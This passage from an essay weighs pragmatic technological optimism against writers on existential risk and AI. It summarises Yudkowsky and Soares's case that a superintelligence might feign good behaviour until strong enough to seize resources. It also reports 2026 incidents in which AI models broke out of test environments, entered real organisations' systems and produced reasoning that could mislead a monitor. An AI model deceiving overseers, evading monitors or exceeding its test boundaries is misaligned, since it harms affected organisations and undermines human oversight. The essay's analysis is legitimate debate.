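Later in the same slides, Stevenson tells his audience, in capitals, that all bets are off, and then that "past performance is not an indicator of future outcomes". Kurzweil's case depends on past performance being an excellent indicator. Both men start from exponential growth, but Kurzweil uses it to put dates on his predictions, while Stevenson uses it to make people less confident that next year will resemble this one.

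Stevenson doesn't always stick to this. In the slides, he also predicts that by 2030 shared transport will save the average American family $5,600 a year and cut oil demand by 30 million barrels a day. When he discusses work, though, he offers two possible futures, "mass unemployment and civil unrest" or a move "from muscle to meaning". Kurzweil expects new industries to supply new jobs, as they did after the Luddites. He worries about the speed of the change and whether people will find their work satisfying, which he calls "a nice problem to have".

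In his slides, Stevenson explains why he won't leave the choice between those futures to the trend. One slide includes a line usually credited to Bill Gates, that automating an inefficient operation will magnify its inefficiency. Stevenson calls the result "artificial stupidity". If a hospital sends patients to the wrong clinic, a faster booking system will send more of them there. He therefore writes that "Technology is a Question" and rejects the idea that it is an answer.

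The two men differ in the same way on energy. Kurzweil expects falling prices to bring about the switch from fossil fuels, while Stevenson expects the owners of those fuels to fight it. Kurzweil told Science Friday that solar and wind power were doubling every four years and at that rate would supply all our energy in about ten. They would grow almost sixfold in that time, so they would already have to supply about 18% of the world's energy for his forecast to hold. That was closer to their share of electricity than of all energy. Stevenson is excited by cheap solar power too, and says on one of his slides that people install half a million panels a day. But he also points to fossil fuel reserves that markets value at $22 trillion and that he considers worthless, and he quotes the old remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it.

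According to Earthbound Report, someone Stevenson interviewed for his first book asked if he was an optimist of the "panglossian variety", after the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that everything is for the best. Stevenson said no. Honigmann calls Kurzweil's extrapolations panglossian too. That is a little unfair, since Kurzweil devotes a chapter to how everything could go wrong, but he does expect the trend that creates the problems to produce most of the solutions as well.

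The two also look for progress in different places. Stevenson told Metcalf in 2019 that people can't be creative in a silo, which is why Silicon Valley "turns out to be so boring", and that true innovation comes from people at the margins and "in the most broken places". The examples in his second book include an urban farmer in Detroit and a former nightclub owner who became a headmaster. His claim has not held up as a general rule about innovation, because in the seven years since he made it, well-funded companies in and around San Francisco have built some of the most consequential technology in the world. It would be more defensible to say that people in broken places know best what needs fixing.

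### The most intelligent machines on the planet

Walker's summary of Stevenson's expectation gives no date, so no event could strictly refute it. But it looks much weaker in December 2026 than it did in 2011. Kurzweil told Science Friday that people had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins before AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of 200 million. In July 2025, systems built by OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. Someone who still thinks humans are the most intelligent machines on the planet now has to argue that skills like these are only a part of intelligence.

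AlphaFold 2 only predicts the shapes of molecules, and Olympiad contestants get four and a half hours for three problems with known solutions. Neither result is much of a guide to how well AI would do at research that takes months, or at deciding which problems deserve that time.

These results make Kurzweil's date of 2029 a more reasonable guess than Stevenson's expectation that humans would probably stay ahead, though they don't establish that Kurzweil will be right.

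### Is an agent a dumb tool?

Stevenson called technology "a dumb tool" when Forces of Geek asked him about smartphones and Twitter, so treating the remark as his theory of AI would be unfair. His advice to anyone who felt overwhelmed was to "turn it off". He added that people worry too easily about new inventions, as Socrates did about writing, and that only you can let go of your values.

Still, it is his clearest statement of how he thinks people and machines are related, and it combines two claims. The first is that a machine has no intelligence of its own. That was true of Twitter's message box, but nobody can sensibly say it about a system that solves Olympiad problems.

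The second claim, that what matters is how people use the machine, has held up better, and it doesn't depend on the machine being dumb. People still choose which tasks to give an AI system, and they remain responsible for what it does. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology defends a current version of this view, describing AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

But using an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without supervision, is different from using a phone. Someone writing a message on a phone chooses every word, whereas an agent given half a day's research chooses most of the steps toward the person's goal, including some she might have forbidden had she thought of them. Danaher allowed for this when he said that AI might be better thought of as replacing human agency than as a tool. How people use the technology still matters,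 but to use it well they need to be able to predict what it will do and check what it has done.

"Turn it off" is also harder advice to follow than it was in 2011. A researcher can decline to use agents, but her competitors may use them, and she will have to live with whatever those agents do. Kurzweil's plan would make the advice even harder to follow, because a person who does half her thinking in the cloud can't disconnect and carry on as before.

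## Catastrophic-risk researchers: can a society learn from its accidents?

Stevenson acknowledged in his *Positive News* essay that new technology could end in disaster, and wrote that the future "could end up being exciting, but short". He said a year of meeting experts had alerted him to "at least five versions of nanotech apocalypse", many disasters in which machines take over or stop working, and biotechnology risks far worse than the 1918 flu.

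He was more specific with Forces of Geek, saying he did not doubt that the world would have "a biotech Three Mile Island and a nanotech 9/11". He said people would die, but he thought the new tools would probably save many more. Researchers who study catastrophic risk would accept that such accidents are likely, but they dispute his assumption that people will be able to count them up afterwards.

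### Accidents a country can survive

The partial meltdown of an American nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody outright, and regulators responded by tightening standards for operator training and control-room design. Stevenson also mentions the attacks of 11 September 2001 among "accidents with our new tools", though they were deliberate and killed nearly 3,000 people. In both cases the country survived and changed its rules, which fits his fourth principle, on accepting mistakes.

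Stevenson makes the same assumption in the essay when he pairs each threat with a benefit. He sets a cheap desalination membrane against a possible water war, and progress on cancer against an engineered pathogen. The membrane might prevent the war, but the cancer treatment doesn't help someone who catches the pathogen. It can only offset the deaths in a total of lives saved and lost, and only if the number of deaths has a limit.

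### When nobody can try again

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global but endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. By this measure, he wrote, even the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples", however tragic for the people they struck. He also listed Chernobyl, so a biotech accident comparable to Three Mile Island would count as a ripple too.

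People know how to handle epidemics, industrial accidents and other smaller disasters because they have had so many. Their laws and instincts reflect what they learned by trial and error. But no generation has been through an existential disaster and passed on the lessons, and Bostrom concluded that there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before they had direct evidence of what it was like.

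Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people can only act on what they know at the time. The physicists did the calculations beforehand because they could not try it and see.

He also thought markets would spend too little on prevention, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. This is awkward for Stevenson, whose heroes are inventors and small towns. Güssing's residents, he says, got cheaper energy from their efforts, but a town that spent money on preventing human extinction would benefit no more than any other town.

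Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued in a paper on nanotechnology that a society can prepare for the future without predicting it, and needs only knowledge, a capacity to learn from experience, attention to the present and resilient institutions. Stevenson's advice to investors, that past performance is no guide, fits this view. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, replied that learning from experience is itself a prediction, because it assumes that the old lesson will fit the new case. Sometimes the lesson doesn't fit. After 2001, airlines reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, and in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain, then crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

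A society that needs foresight may still lack it, though. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just behind the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion, but a government that had used it to set its budget would have spent the most on guarding against self-replicating robots, which still don't exist.

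Bostrom and Stevenson also have more in common than their reputations suggest, since both worried about gloom. Bostrom thought people had neglected the subject partly because they dislike thinking about depressing things, and he said the point was not to "wallow in gloom and doom". The experiments on climate messages only partly support this worry.

### A worked example

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a group of new technologies saves a million lives a year and causes one accident each decade that kills 100,000 people. Over a decade, the technologies save 10 million people and kill 100,000. Most people would accept that tradeoff, and Stevenson had this comparison in mind.

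If each decade also carries a 1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone, the chance of such a disaster is nearly 10% over a century (1 − 0.99^10) and 63% over a thousand years. With eight billion people alive, the 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths in the first decade, eight times the number of lives saved.

If the technologies saved 10 million lives a year instead of one million, the expected total for a decade would slightly favour them, at least counting only people alive today and not the later generations who would never be born. But an expected total treats gains and losses as if they could offset each other over time. A society that loses a decade's gains to an ordinary accident can make them up in the next decade, which is impossible after an extinction.

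The example depends heavily on the risk staying at 1%. If people learned enough in each decade to halve the risk in the next, the total for the century would be only about 2%. So a pragmatic optimist can accept that unrecoverable disasters are possible, but he has to show that people can learn from small accidents how to avoid unrecoverable ones.

### Only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people could not learn from accidents with superintelligence.

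Engineers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, rather than by writing its goals into it. Nobody can yet read from those numbers what the system will pursue when it has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its aims to match the intended ones only loosely. They argue that a system much more capable than people, if it had different aims, would have reason to take the resources people live on, and to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

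Yudkowsky and Soares argue that learning from accidents fails with superintelligence, because engineers can study an AI safely only while it is too weak to defeat them, but need their methods to work once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can rehearse for years on the ground but can't repair if it fails on its way to Mars. The two want governments to agree to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

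If the first steps are right, the conclusion about accidents follows. The weakest step is the claim that the decisive moment would be very different from everything before it. If AI improves gradually, and many companies have systems of similar strength, engineers will see a series of failures, each a little more dangerous than the last, and much of what they learn may still apply at the decisive moment. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even with gradual improvement, there is a point beyond which a failure is final. That is true, but the argument for despair also depends on the systems just before that point being poor guides to the ones just after it. A system that hides its aims would be a poor guide, but it is still disputed whether training will produce one.

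Stevenson may never have found this argument compelling, because in 2011 he expected humans to remain the most intelligent machines on the planet.

### Resilience, if there is time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed case for learning as we go. They consider loss of control over a superintelligence speculative, and think governments should prioritize resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They would rather protect the likely targets of misuse than rely on making every AI model refuse harmful requests. Email filters, for example, catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They also oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because one failure could then do more damage and everybody else would be less prepared.

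They are confident because they think technology spreads slowly. They argue that a laboratory can invent something quickly, but businesses and public services take decades to reorganise around it, and are slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. An AI would have to do minor tasks well before anyone trusted it with important ones, so people would notice during the minor tasks if it misunderstood its instructions.

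Stevenson can't simply adopt this answer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow enough for people to learn from one accident before the next. Stevenson expects it to be exponential, which leaves less time for an inquiry as technologies combine faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also give regulators a large role, while Stevenson told Forces of Geek that solutions for energy and the environment would come "not from governments but from the network". A network of inventors is good at spreading a better way to graze cattle, but none of its members has the authority to make another stop what they are doing.

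### Nielsen's wiser optimist

The scientist Michael Nielsen, who wrote an online textbook on neural networks, shares Stevenson's enthusiasm for invention but takes superintelligence much more seriously. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes a personal crisis in which he came to doubt that his several years of work on AI had been wise. He considered changing career, becoming an activist against AI and withdrawing the textbook.

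Nielsen fears "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks that people will probably discover some if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up. He admits that he is relying partly on intuition, and suspects that physicists and chemists find such recipes more plausible than economists do because they have a better feel for what may still be undiscovered in matter. He cites Admiral William Leahy as a warning against confidence. Leahy knew explosives well and had taught physics and chemistry, yet he insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

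Stevenson's third principle, on sharing ideas, needs an exception for dangerous discoveries. Sharing a method of restoring farmland does little harm if the method disappoints, but a dangerous discovery can't be taken back. Both Bostrom and Nielsen cite Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally made a version of mousepox that killed the mice, including half of those that had been vaccinated. The researchers published the result in the open literature.

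Nielsen would agree with Stevenson that it matters how people use a tool, and that is why he is alarmed. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could still be disastrous if the owner were a doomsday cult. He therefore thinks the amount of power a technology confers matters more than whether people control it. Stevenson's remark that technology is "a dumb tool", which he meant as reassurance, is less reassuring when one user in a billion could use the tool to kill most of the others.

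Nielsen remains an optimist of a sort. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have a knack for coming through. Nielsen thinks people have handled the problems created by technology surprisingly well, and says he would probably leave the worry to later generations if superintelligence were not approaching. But he doubts this success will continue if new dangers arrive much faster. He asks how a civilisation can supply enough safety to match its new powers, whereas Stevenson mostly asks how it can spread the solutions it already has.

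Stevenson's sixth principle is to follow the evidence, but evidence is hard to find here. Nielsen points out that if a human can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would also lead people to prevent the disaster, and anyone able to write one has good reason not to publish the details. These points are fair, but they make his position both hard to prove and hard to refute, and someone with a worse argument could use them to excuse a lack of evidence.

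The philosopher Carissa Véliz has a more sceptical reply that suits Stevenson's temperament. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) advises people who hear that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030 to ask who made the forecast, what data it rests on and who gains if they believe it. That is good advice, particularly when the forecaster runs an AI company, but the same questions apply to reassuring forecasts. She also reminds readers that humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for a long time. This is weak comfort, because people can look back on that record only if the worst has not happened.

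### What the companies learned in 2026

Both sides could cite several AI accidents from 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident. The Claude models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open.

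The company responded much as a pragmatic optimist would wish. It notified the organisations affected and searched 481 million records for similar cases, finding none as serious. It tightened its test environments, added new tests and monitors, and agreed to give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, wide access for an independent investigation. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the worst of the models involved.

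The timing is less encouraging. The earliest incident happened in January, but the company didn't discover it until August because its first search had missed a batch of records. The other three incidents involved different models, at least some of them newer. If the company had noticed the January incident at once, it might have learned enough to prevent some of the later ones.

Anthropic also misread its findings. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly, and that it had relied too much on their stated beliefs. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead the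 monitor too.

It is also unclear how much safer the newer models are. In the recreated test they took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic is cautious about what that implies for the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares would recognise the difficulty, because the engineers want to know what a system will do when the stakes are real but can't safely test it under those conditions.

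The incidents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's assurance that AI systems will have to prove reliable on minor tasks first, because these models did damage while the company was still testing them. But the damage was limited, and the company believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this sort of mundane engineering remedy.

On balance, the incidents show that people can learn from an AI accident when the AI doesn't try to hide it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. Even so, it took seven months to find one of the four incidents. A model that hid its actions, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear, would have been harder to catch. Anthropic wants a coordinated slowdown in AI development to give safety research time to keep up.

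A separate dispute shows how hard it can be to tell when a warning is due. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning, a view it published nearly four months later, in November.

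### Stevenson on AI since 2023

Stevenson has had at least one public occasion to discuss these questions. Hay Festival's *AI* (2024) advertises a conversation titled "AI: Nothing to Fear?", in which he and the writer and comedian Timandra Harkness talked to the environmentalist Martin Wright. In its description, the festival contrasts "a looming apocalypse" with a new golden age and asks how best to tame "the AI tiger". It does not report which outcome Stevenson thought more likely or how he proposed to manage AI.

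His podcast offers little more. Keep It Light Media's descriptions of fifth-series episodes from September 2023 to March 2024 cover pets, bananas, neurodiversity and talking to children about the climate, among many other topics, but like those for the sixth series, they don't present AI as the subject. An episode in March 2026 dealt with people's inability to tolerate uncertainty, a problem close to that of preparing for a disaster nobody has seen, but its description mentions only bad decisions in general. The three speakers have probably mentioned AI at some point in their hour-long conversations about the future, so the descriptions show only that it was not a main topic.

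Stevenson's biography on the website of his publisher, Profile Books, lists four of the questions he helps organisations with: climate change, inequality, the retreat of democracy and the failure of markets to price risk properly. AI is not among the four, but the last is close to Bostrom's point that markets undersupply protection against existential risk.

Others have expressed views on AI that a reader of Stevenson might expect from him. In the lecture *Time to write our own rules*, Lane Fox (2026), the co-founder of lastminute.com, is optimistic about what the next fifty years could bring but much less so about what will happen "if we simply leave things to take their course". Stevenson has not put the same view on record. His early interviews, his essay and the podcast descriptions do not show whether he thinks an AI could cause a disaster with no recovery, whether he would support a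 halt to building superintelligence, or what he made of the incidents of 2026.
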